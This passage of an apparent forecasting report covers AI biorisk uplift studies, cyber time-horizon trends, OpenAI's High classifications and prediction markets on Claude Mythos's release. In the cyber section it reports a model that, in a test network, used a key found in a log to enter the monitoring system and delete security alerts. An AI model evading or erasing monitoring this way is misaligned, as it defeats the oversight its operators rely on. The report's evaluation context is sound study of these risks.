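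A group called the Risk Threshold Forecasting community ran a separate Metaculus series in which forecasters gave dates instead of probabilities. Each question drew only one to three forecasters, so the results are individual opinions. The biology question, Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), opened on 1 July 2025 and had one forecaster, whose date for High was 14 April 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, so the forecast was nine months late. A copy of the page from 16 November 2025, four months after the release, still shows the April date, most likely because the forecaster never returned to the question.

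On a strict reading of the question, the forecaster's April date was not too late. The question asks when OpenAI will first report that a system "has achieved" the High level, and a precautionary classification is not quite such a report. On that reading, the July 2025 classification does not count, and the April date might even prove too early, since OpenAI was still only "treating" its models as High in 2026.

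The looser reading is more useful to forecasters, because stronger safeguards and public notice both date from the precautionary announcement. 

By that standard, *AI and Biological Risk* was also slightly late. Written after both companies had taken precautions, it judged that models were not quite able to guide novices and gave a median of late 2025. It noted that *AI 2027* had forecast a model offering "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons" at about the same time. Both dates refer to the ability itself, so the companies' announcements do not settle whether the forecasts were right.

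### A virology test and the odds of an epidemic

In a study with a different purpose, specialists made the same kind of error as the survey's respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published the study in July 2025 and summarised it in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in general forecasting) to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI models could do certain things.

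One of those things was to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, two research organisations, developed the test with 57 virologists. Its 322 questions, described in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, concern practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment has failed. The test was meant to measure knowledge that people usually pick up by doing the work, which earlier tests had mostly missed.

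Models were already that good when the study came out. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. On those questions, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. *AI and Biological Risk* judged that this was probably enough to match a top team. Epoch AI says the study's superforecasters and biologists "drastically" underestimated uplift, and compares their mistake to the one in the AI Digest survey.

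The risk estimates show how much each group thought the test mattered:

| Condition | Experts, median annual risk | Superforecasters, median annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| Models match a top virology team on the test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Models help 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus, write plausible attack plans, and help non-experts obtain restricted DNA nine times in ten | 2.3% | 3% |

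The experts found success on the written test nearly as alarming as success with real novices. The superforecasters less than doubled their estimate for success on the test but multiplied it by eight for success with novices. This suggests they thought a model could be excellent at answering questions about laboratory work and still not help a beginner much in the lab.

A model had apparently met the first condition by the time of publication, so the experts' answers implied a risk of about 1.5% a year. But when the institute questioned a new panel later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so the figures are not strictly comparable. People may not change their minds as much as they predict they will, or the second panel may have had less confidence in the test.

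### Novices in a real laboratory

The new panel's main job was to predict the results of a trial that bears directly on the 2025 crossings. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the internet and AI models, while the other 76 could use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

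The models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had taken its precaution. Active Site had the models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous questions) turned off. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instructions for the experiments. They had to find out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

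Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce that difference. The group with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and did so about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

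The panel had expected much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare its medians with the outcome:

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

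The median for the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the actual result, perhaps because experts forget how hard it was to begin. The groups are small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. But the whole panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, and AI had no measurable effect. In the forecasts about biology in 2025, then, the AI Digest respondents underestimated how soon a company would announce serious help to novices, while the panel overestimated how much help novices would get.

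The trial does not show that the companies were wrong to take precautions. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The upper end of the pooled estimate, 2.62, means that AI could have had a substantial effect. Although this was the largest trial of its kind, a developer required to show that its model is below the threshold could not have done so with these results.

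It could not have had them in time either. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned launch, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were doing their lab work. Written tests had been a quick and cheap way to rule out danger while models scored below experts. Once models outscored the experts, the tests could no longer do this, and nothing equally quick replaced them. This largely explains why the crossings of 2025 were precautionary.

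Other studies found larger effects, mostly for work at a desk. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran a study in which people worked through ten biology tasks on a computer, the longest taking up to 13 hours. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

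Some of the gap exists because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, but the British institute also reports from internal studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggested the same, but its ten participants were too few to establish anything. The review adds that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. That matters for the High threshold, which concerns people with basic relevant training. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, but the study excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the main techniques.

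Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the conversations and notebooks and traced the null result to a step that needs no manual skill. The most obvious explanation had been that laboratory skill can't be learned from text, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. In the DNA task, however, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection, which is work done on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as having chosen correctly because the right pieces were somewhere among those they requested, but only 29 used the right pieces with the right method in their last attempt.

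Twelve people finished the DNA task, a success rate at the bench of 21% measured against 56 people or 41% measured against 29. The models had often given wrong advice, and many of the failures came before hands-on skill mattered much. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

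Forecasters who have seen the first trial's results do not expect much higher completion rates in a repeat. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The panel's median forecast for a repeat of the trial was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The panel's earlier forecasts were too high, but these may be too low because the panel made them before the reanalysis traced part of the failure to errors that newer models no longer make.

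Developers were still relying largely on desk exercises late in 2026. To test its Beam model, the AI company Reflection had novices write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some with Beam and some with Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the study as small and not statistically significant, and notes that the company's laboratory trials for more capable models are in their early stages.

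## Cybersecurity: extrapolating the trend to the High threshold, 2025 to early 2026

Hacking is easier to measure than laboratory biology because all the work takes place on a computer. A tester can hide a short piece of text (a "flag") in a vulnerable system and count an attack as successful only if the model retrieves it. People compete at the same kind of puzzle in capture-the-flag contests, so there are also some records of how long skilled humans take. By 2025, these tests and records had given forecasters several years of comparable measurements, which biology lacked, and they tried to extrapolate from them.

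### From a trend to a date

The usual method comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers found that the length of software task that leading models could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months for six years. Applied to hacking, the method has five steps:

1. Choose tasks of very different lengths, from a few seconds to many hours.
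2. Measure or estimate how long a skilled person takes on each.
3. Run each model on the tasks and fit a curve that gives its chance of success at any length. The length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard, is the model's time horizon.
4. Plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential, which gives a doubling time.
5. Pick the horizon that stands for the threshold and read off the date when the fitted line reaches it.

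Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, explains that the curve in the third step comes from a theory for comparing students who sat different exams. Written in terms of task length, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h divided by 4^(1/k). If k is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so "one hour" and "15 minutes" can describe the same model.

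The fifth step takes one line of arithmetic:

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold horizon ÷ present horizon)

The forecaster has to judge how many hours of time horizon correspond to the High threshold, and the forecast date depends heavily on that choice. The data don't determine the number, because OpenAI defines High by what a model can do to real targets, some of them reasonably well defended, whereas most test tasks have no defenders.

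### How long is a hacking task?

In June 2025, Peters, a software engineer who paid for the research himself, did a study that combined five sets of tasks, 552 tasks in all. The shortest were terminal commands that an expert types in about a second, and the longest was Cybench's 25-hour problem. He found that the horizon for hacking was doubling about every five months and that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

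Peters estimated from this that the horizon could reach a full week in "a little over five years". His rounded figures give a shorter time. A calendar week is 10.7 doublings from six minutes, which would take about four and a half years, and a 40-hour working week is 8.6 doublings, which would take about 3.6 years. The working week seems the better comparison, since the horizon measures working time.

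Peters readily admitted that the study was rough. Only the Cybench tasks had recorded human times, and he estimated most of the others with help from an AI model. Each model had one attempt at each task, and o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3, probably by chance. He fitted the trend to seven models, none of them released between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because developers had withdrawn older ones such as GPT-4. Many of the tasks had almost certainly been in the models' training data, and he caught several models searching the web for published solutions before he tightened their network access.

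Using its own tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the 50% horizon was still under ten minutes in early 2023 but had passed one hour by mid-2025, when Peters's estimate was six minutes. Peters had noticed a similar gap between his result and METR's figure of about an hour for software. He suggested that part of it came from measuring tasks by the times of elite contest teams, who work fast and so make a task look short. Human baselines vary a good deal. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, measured hacking tasks by the time a team of five top professionals would need. A tenfold difference in the present horizon equals 3.3 doublings, so two forecasters who agreed on a five-month doubling time and on the threshold horizon could still disagree about the date by nearly a year and a half.

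They might not agree on the doubling time either. In November 2025, AISI estimated it at eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability, and called this an upper bound. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months at 80% reliability, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared.

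The starting point probably explains much of the change. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, repeated the exercise in 2026 with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019, but 5.7 months counting from 2024. Peters may have been a little lucky that his estimate of five months is close to the recent figures, because he fitted it to models going back to 2019, for which Lyptus found a rate only about half as fast.

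| Estimate | Period | Reliability | Doubling time | A horizon from the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | 7 months | About 1 hour |
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | 5 months | 6 minutes, mid-2025 |
| AISI, November 2025 | From early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | Over 1 hour at 50%, mid-2025 |
| AISI, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
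| Lyptus Research | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | About 3 hours, early 2026 |

AISI warned that its fitted curve was neither a prediction nor a law. In a November 2025 update, Peters thought a horizon was useful mainly because policymakers could understand it. Still, anyone can quickly turn a published doubling time into a date.

### An eight-hour example

Suppose that a model counts as High when it succeeds 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. No developer defines High this way, and the eight hours is an illustration based on a working day. AISI estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 4.9 times (log₂ 30).

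At the old rate of eight months per doubling, that takes 39 months, to December 2028, while at the newer rate of 4.7 months it takes 23 months, to August 2027. Three months of further research at AISI had moved the forecast 16 months earlier, with the threshold unchanged.

The newer doubling time looks fairly solid. When AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn, it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which puts the wait for High at 20 to 25 months. But this range leaves out larger uncertainties. Setting the High threshold at one hour instead of eight cuts the wait at the newer rate from 23 months to nine. The starting horizon is uncertain too. METR's estimate for one OpenAI model in late 2025, on software tasks, was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Those ends are 2.2 doublings apart, or about ten months at AISI's newer rate. A single model can also lie above or below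 the fitted line, so it is safer to start from the line than from Sonnet 4.5.

### OpenAI's warnings

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the coding model that it released on 18 November 2025 fell short of High. The company expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future" but gave no date. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag problems had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it was now planning and testing as though each new model could reach High.

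A rise of 49 points in three months can't be extended in a straight line, because another such rise would take the score past 100%. Time horizons avoid this problem because they have no built-in ceiling, so long as testers can find longer tasks. The scores can also overstate how useful a model would be to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, because OpenAI ran each problem 16 times and reported how often a model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts.

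Much of the improvement came from stamina. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could compress its notes on earlier work and carry on when its working memory filled up, a process that OpenAI calls compaction, whereas earlier models tended to lose the thread. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, made little use of this feature and found no improvement at all:

| Irregular's challenges solved | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
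|---|---|---|
| Easy (18) | 17 | 17 |
| Medium (17) | 11 | 9 |
| Hard (6) | 1 | 0 |

Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the ability to work for long periods had forced the company to act. He added that defenders would catch this sort of brute-force attack "pretty easily". That is relevant to the High threshold because part of its definition concerns reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI also described High a little differently in its December post. There, a model could qualify if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems, which sounds easier than the automation the framework requires. A forecaster who relied on the December wording had reason to expect an earlier date.

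### The first High model

The crossing came on 5 February 2026, 57 days after the December warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes that model's release as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also High, and OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra mentions it among the previous models assessed at that level.

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. It used one test for each skill, each with a cutoff score. Passing all three was necessary for High but not sufficient. Every earlier model had missed at least one cutoff. GPT-5.2-Codex, which came between the November warning and the crossing, fell short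 on consistency.

GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, although it only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag problems. CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, has a model attack web applications with real flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on it, up from 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI used 34 applications and three attempts at each, so the difference is about three more successes in 102 attempts. With a luckier set of runs, GPT-5.2-Codex might have met this cutoff too.

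The clearer gain was on OpenAI's simulated networks, where the model has to plan a whole intrusion and chain several exploits. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, figure out how it worked and then break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another, the model set off security alerts, found a key left in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had not intended this route and closed it.

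Other evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex might fall short of High. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model failed the scenario about evading detection once OpenAI had closed the unintended route. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking did at least as well in all three categories, though the two models ran with different software around them. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a harder Irregular test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, so its classification was precautionary.

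Sam Altman was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". A forecasting question that required a definite statement from OpenAI could therefore have resolved either way.

Some real attacks were already highly automated by then. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, a figure Peters cites in his update. The campaign makes it plausible that the ability arrived somewhat before the announcement, but it doesn't prove that a High model existed in 2025, because people still did the rest of the work.

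As in biology, the threshold crossing and the general release happened at the same time. Anyone with an account could use GPT-5.3-Codex, including most of its advanced hacking abilities, while OpenAI monitored for misuse. People who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep that access.

The small Metaculus series that was nine months late on biology was much closer on cybersecurity. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) gave 20 April 2026 as the date for High, 74 days after GPT-5.3-Codex launched. Again, the forecast came from one person. The question opened on 1 July 2025, but the forecaster may have revised the date after that, so it is hard to say how far ahead they predicted the crossing.

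The eight-hour example did far worse, giving a date 18 months too late even at the faster rate. By February 2026, about four months after Sonnet 4.5, that rate implied an 80% horizon of only half an hour. To get the right date, a forecaster would have had to say in advance that half an hour of reliable expert work was enough for High. Few people would have chosen such a low level, though it is not absurd, because a model that can reliably do half an hour's work can sometimes do much longer work. The failure lies mainly in the fifth step of the method, because OpenAI's decision depended on cutoffs for three tests, and those cutoffs had no known equivalent in hours.

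### Did Mythos Preview break the trend?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, at first only for approved organisations, and AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month. AISI found that both models were well above the trend lines implied by both of its doubling times.

AISI's set of tasks included only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt. On these tasks, models had passed the illustrative eight-hour level within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5, whereas the faster trend had implied 23 months. The sample is small and AISI had few human timings for these tasks, so a new doubling time calculated from them would be unreliable. But no plausible correction to the timings would bring the results back in line with the earlier trend.

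The results also showed that the method can't find where a model begins to fail if the model hardly ever fails on the tasks. AISI's longest task was 12 hours, and AISI could calculate a horizon only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates were too high to fit a curve. The published horizons therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do. In AISI's simulated corporate network, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

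The jump also appears in results on that network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. As of February 2026, the best single run by any model had completed 22 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts. Neither network had active defenders, and in both tests the attacker started with access to the network. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-time break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

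The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress on 4 June that the abilities of the latest models "remain on trend". The Forum's six member companies include Anthropic and OpenAI. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) bases this claim on two kinds of evidence, neither of which measures how well models build exploits.

One was SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software engineering. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%, which Meserole considered only slightly above the projection. But the scores are equally consistent with a jump in ability, because Mythos Preview beat a forecast that earlier models had missed and failed about a third as often as they did. A large improvement in ability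 may raise a score only slightly when the score is already near the maximum.

Meserole's other evidence was a series of discoveries of previously unknown flaws: one in a contest in 2024, 15 by researchers at Berkeley in spring 2025, and about 20 by a Google system that summer. These show that nobody should have been astonished when models found serious flaws in 2026, which was the testimony's main point. They do not establish a rate, because different teams with different budgets searched different software. Meserole also did not fit a trend line that Mythos Preview could have departed from.

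A week later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) resolved part of the disagreement by distinguishing between discovering a flaw and developing an exploit for it. An attacker has to do both, but the evidence for a jump is much better for exploit development than for discovery.

For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. A forecaster who extended the line perfectly would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview at exploit development in about November 2026 instead of April. The index draws on AISI's tests, among others, so it is not fully independent confirmation of AISI's result.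 But the jump also appeared on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer benchmarks on which models could still score higher.

Epoch AI also found two reasons why some people had thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version in April. Several older benchmarks were also too close to solved to show a difference between the two models.

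The evidence on discovering flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much money. Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of curl one minor flaw and four false alarms, though other AI tools had already searched that very widely used software. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in discovery lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

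Meserole's view is therefore defensible for finding flaws, where models had been improving visibly for two years and nobody has shown a clear break from the trend, but it is hard to defend for developing exploits. This matters for the High threshold because OpenAI's definition requires a model to exploit the flaws it finds or to carry out whole attacks, and measured performance on both moved well ahead of the trend.

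In a later version of its index, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was also very far above the earlier trend. One such model might be a fluke, but with two from rival companies, it seems more likely that progress had sped up. If so, any date extrapolated from the line fitted before April 2026 would be too late.

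## Predicting general release: Claude Mythos and the betting markets, March to September 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their crossings in 2025 and early 2026, they put each model on general release at the same time, so nobody needed a separate forecast of the release date. But in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. People had already begun betting on its public release date, some with play money on Manifold and others with real money on the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi. A contract on either exchange pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

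### From the leak to Project Glasswing

On 26 March, Fortune reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in an unsecured store of web files (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The draft described a fully trained model, Claude Mythos, in a new tier above Opus, which had been Anthropic's most powerful. Anthropic thought the model was far ahead of any other in hacking and planned to give organisations that defend software a head start with it. According to the draft, the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. The next day, Polymarket opened a market on its release date.

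Anthropic made the limited release on 7 April through Project Glasswing, a programme in which approved organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners and reports that Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it eventually wanted its customers to have "Mythos-class models" once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

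### Forecasts that moved the wrong way

The general release came on 9 June, 63 days after the limited one. In the weeks between, the forecasts got worse. On 19 April, traders in Manifold's market *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* gave June a 32% chance, more than any other month, and "November or later" 14%. By 9 May, June had fallen to 20% and "November or later" had risen to 37%. The median moved from about the end of June to September.

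Polymarket's traders also lost confidence in a release by 30 June. The contract for that date stood at 21 cents on 2 May, according to Papermarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026), a copy of the exchange's page. By 14 May it had fallen to 11 cents, according to Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026).

| Date | Market | Chance of general release by 30 June | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
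| 19 April | Manifold | 49% | 0.26 |
| 2 May | Polymarket | 21% | 0.62 |
| 9 May | Manifold | 26% | 0.55 |
| 14 May | Polymarket | 11% | 0.79 |

These scores treat the model that Anthropic released on 9 June as the one in the question.

The price of the 30 June contract on Polymarket halved between 2 and 14 May while only about $12,400 was traded, taking its total volume from $78,161 to $90,560. By the day after the release, the total was about $810,000, but some of that came from people paying 99.9 cents for an outcome they already knew. Trading volume is therefore a poor guide to how much thought went into a price. Records of volume also differ. One copy of Polymarket's data gives $1.21 million for the contract on release by 9 June, and another gives $791,800.

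No single event explains the pessimism of early May. According to Polymarket's page from 14 May, Anthropic had extended access to large Japanese banks and refused a request from China. Traders may have concluded that the limited release would last. The approaching deadline would also have lowered the price a little, but it can't explain why Manifold's traders moved probability to November or later.

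### Reasons to expect it soon, and reasons to wait

Anthropic's pace was one reason to expect an early release. The company released Opus 4.6 in early February, then Opus 4.7, then Opus 4.8 on 28 May, or a new Opus about every eight weeks. A company that moves this fast will probably not keep its best model off the market for long. However, the pace is good evidence only that some model will appear, and weaker evidence of how strong that model will be.

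Competition was another reason. In April, Anthropic expected similar hacking abilities to spread soon to other developers, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release later that month. A developer that holds back a model loses more business and prevents less harm when customers can buy something similar elsewhere. Octagon's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* (2026), an analysis of the Kalshi market, credits competition and a $65 billion funding round with speeding up the release. That is plausible, but Octagon infers it from the timing, and Anthropic said the reason was better safeguards.

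Computing cost, however, was a reason to expect a later release. In the leaked drafts, which The Decoder quotes, Anthropic wanted to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Its April price for Glasswing members was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. Traders in Manifold's *Which of the following will be true about the rumored “Claude Mythos”?* gave an 86% chance that the model would cost at least three times as much per output token as Opus 4.6. The public version cost twice as much as Opus. Anthropic had cut the price by 60% in two months, so the April price was a poor guide for forecasters who treated cost as a lasting obstacle.

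Anthropic's safety claims were the hardest evidence to interpret. Its statement that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview remained true, because the public got a successor instead. Anyone who took the statement to cover all models of similar ability would have expected too long a wait. On 28 May, when it announced Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that it expected to bring Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks". Five days later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the company had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need. Anthropic released the successor a week after that.

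The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The second concerned safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Anthropic gave up some precision to release the model sooner, knowing that its safeguards would also catch harmless requests. An outsider could hardly have predicted this compromise, but the phrase "in the coming weeks" strongly suggested that Anthropic would find one. OpenAI's warnings before its first High models had been useful in the same way, because each company controlled the decision it was giving notice of.

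Kalshi's traders were slow to react to Anthropic's notice. According to Octagon, the price for release before 1 July was still 27% a week later, on 4 June, when it began to rise. The price for release before 1 September had already risen to 87% two days earlier, so traders did expect a release, but they took "weeks" to mean most of the summer.

### One release, two results

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers to detect risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When they flag a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for Mythos 5. It reports that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switch to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable performs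 about as well as Mythos 5.

Polymarket decided that Anthropic had released Mythos to the public, while Kalshi decided that it had not. Polymarket had written two versions of its rules, one for the contracts that traders had been buying since spring and a broader one for the 9 June contract.

| Clause | Polymarket, older wording | Polymarket, newer wording | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model counts | One named "Claude Mythos", or one that Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting confirms is the leaked model | One with "Mythos" in its official name, or one that Anthropic describes as "Mythos-class" or similar | "A model called Mythos" |
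| Who must have access | The general public; an open beta or open rolling waitlist counts, a closed beta does not | The same | The public, outside a closed beta; an expensive subscription is acceptable |
| Fable 5 | Passes on access, doubtful on identity | Passes both | Passes on access, fails on name |
| Mythos 5 | Fails on access | Fails on access | Passes on name, fails on access |

Kalshi's rules required a model to have the Mythos name and be open to the public, and neither new model met both conditions. Mythos 5 was open only to approved organisations, and Fable 5 was open to everyone but lacked the required name. The clause about expensive subscriptions did not make Mythos 5 qualify, because the public could not buy access at any price.

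Polymarket's newer wording left little room for argument. Anthropic called Fable 5 a Mythos-class model in its first sentence about it, and Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026), an archive of Polymarket data, records the official resolution as Yes.

It is less clear whether Fable 5 meets the older wording. Fable 5 is not named Mythos, so to count it had to be the same model as the one in the leak. But the leaked draft described a model that Anthropic had finished training by March, and Anthropic presented Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Press coverage did not settle the point. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) placed Fable 5 in the same class as Mythos, which does not make it the same model. Traders still priced a contract with the older wording at 99.9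 cents (Polymarket, 2026). They apparently expected the exchange to follow the spirit of the question, and they were right if the question is read that way.

On Kalshi, the price for release before 1 August fell from 92% to 10% on the day. The price for release before 15 June had climbed on rumours of a public launch on 9 June, and it fell from 61% to 1% even though the rumours were correct. Octagon reports that some traders accused Kalshi of enforcing its rules arbitrarily, but the complaint is weak because Kalshi applied the rule as written. The rules were careless in one detail, however, since a copy in Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* names OpenAI as the source that would verify the outcome.

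Manifold's markets had shown for months that the public model might not be called Mythos. In April, traders in *Will "Mythos-class" model be called Mythos?* gave that name only a 59% chance. On 9 May, *What will "Mythos-class" model be called?* had "Mythos" at 77%. Kalshi's contract required both a release and the name, so its probability could not exceed that of the name alone. Even if a release before August had been certain, Manifold's 77% would have justified a price of at most 77 cents, but Kalshi traders were paying 92. They were right about the release, but because the contract also required the name, a 92% forecast scores a very poor 0.85 under Kalshi's rules, compared with less than 0.01 under Polymarket's newer ones.

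### The repeat in September

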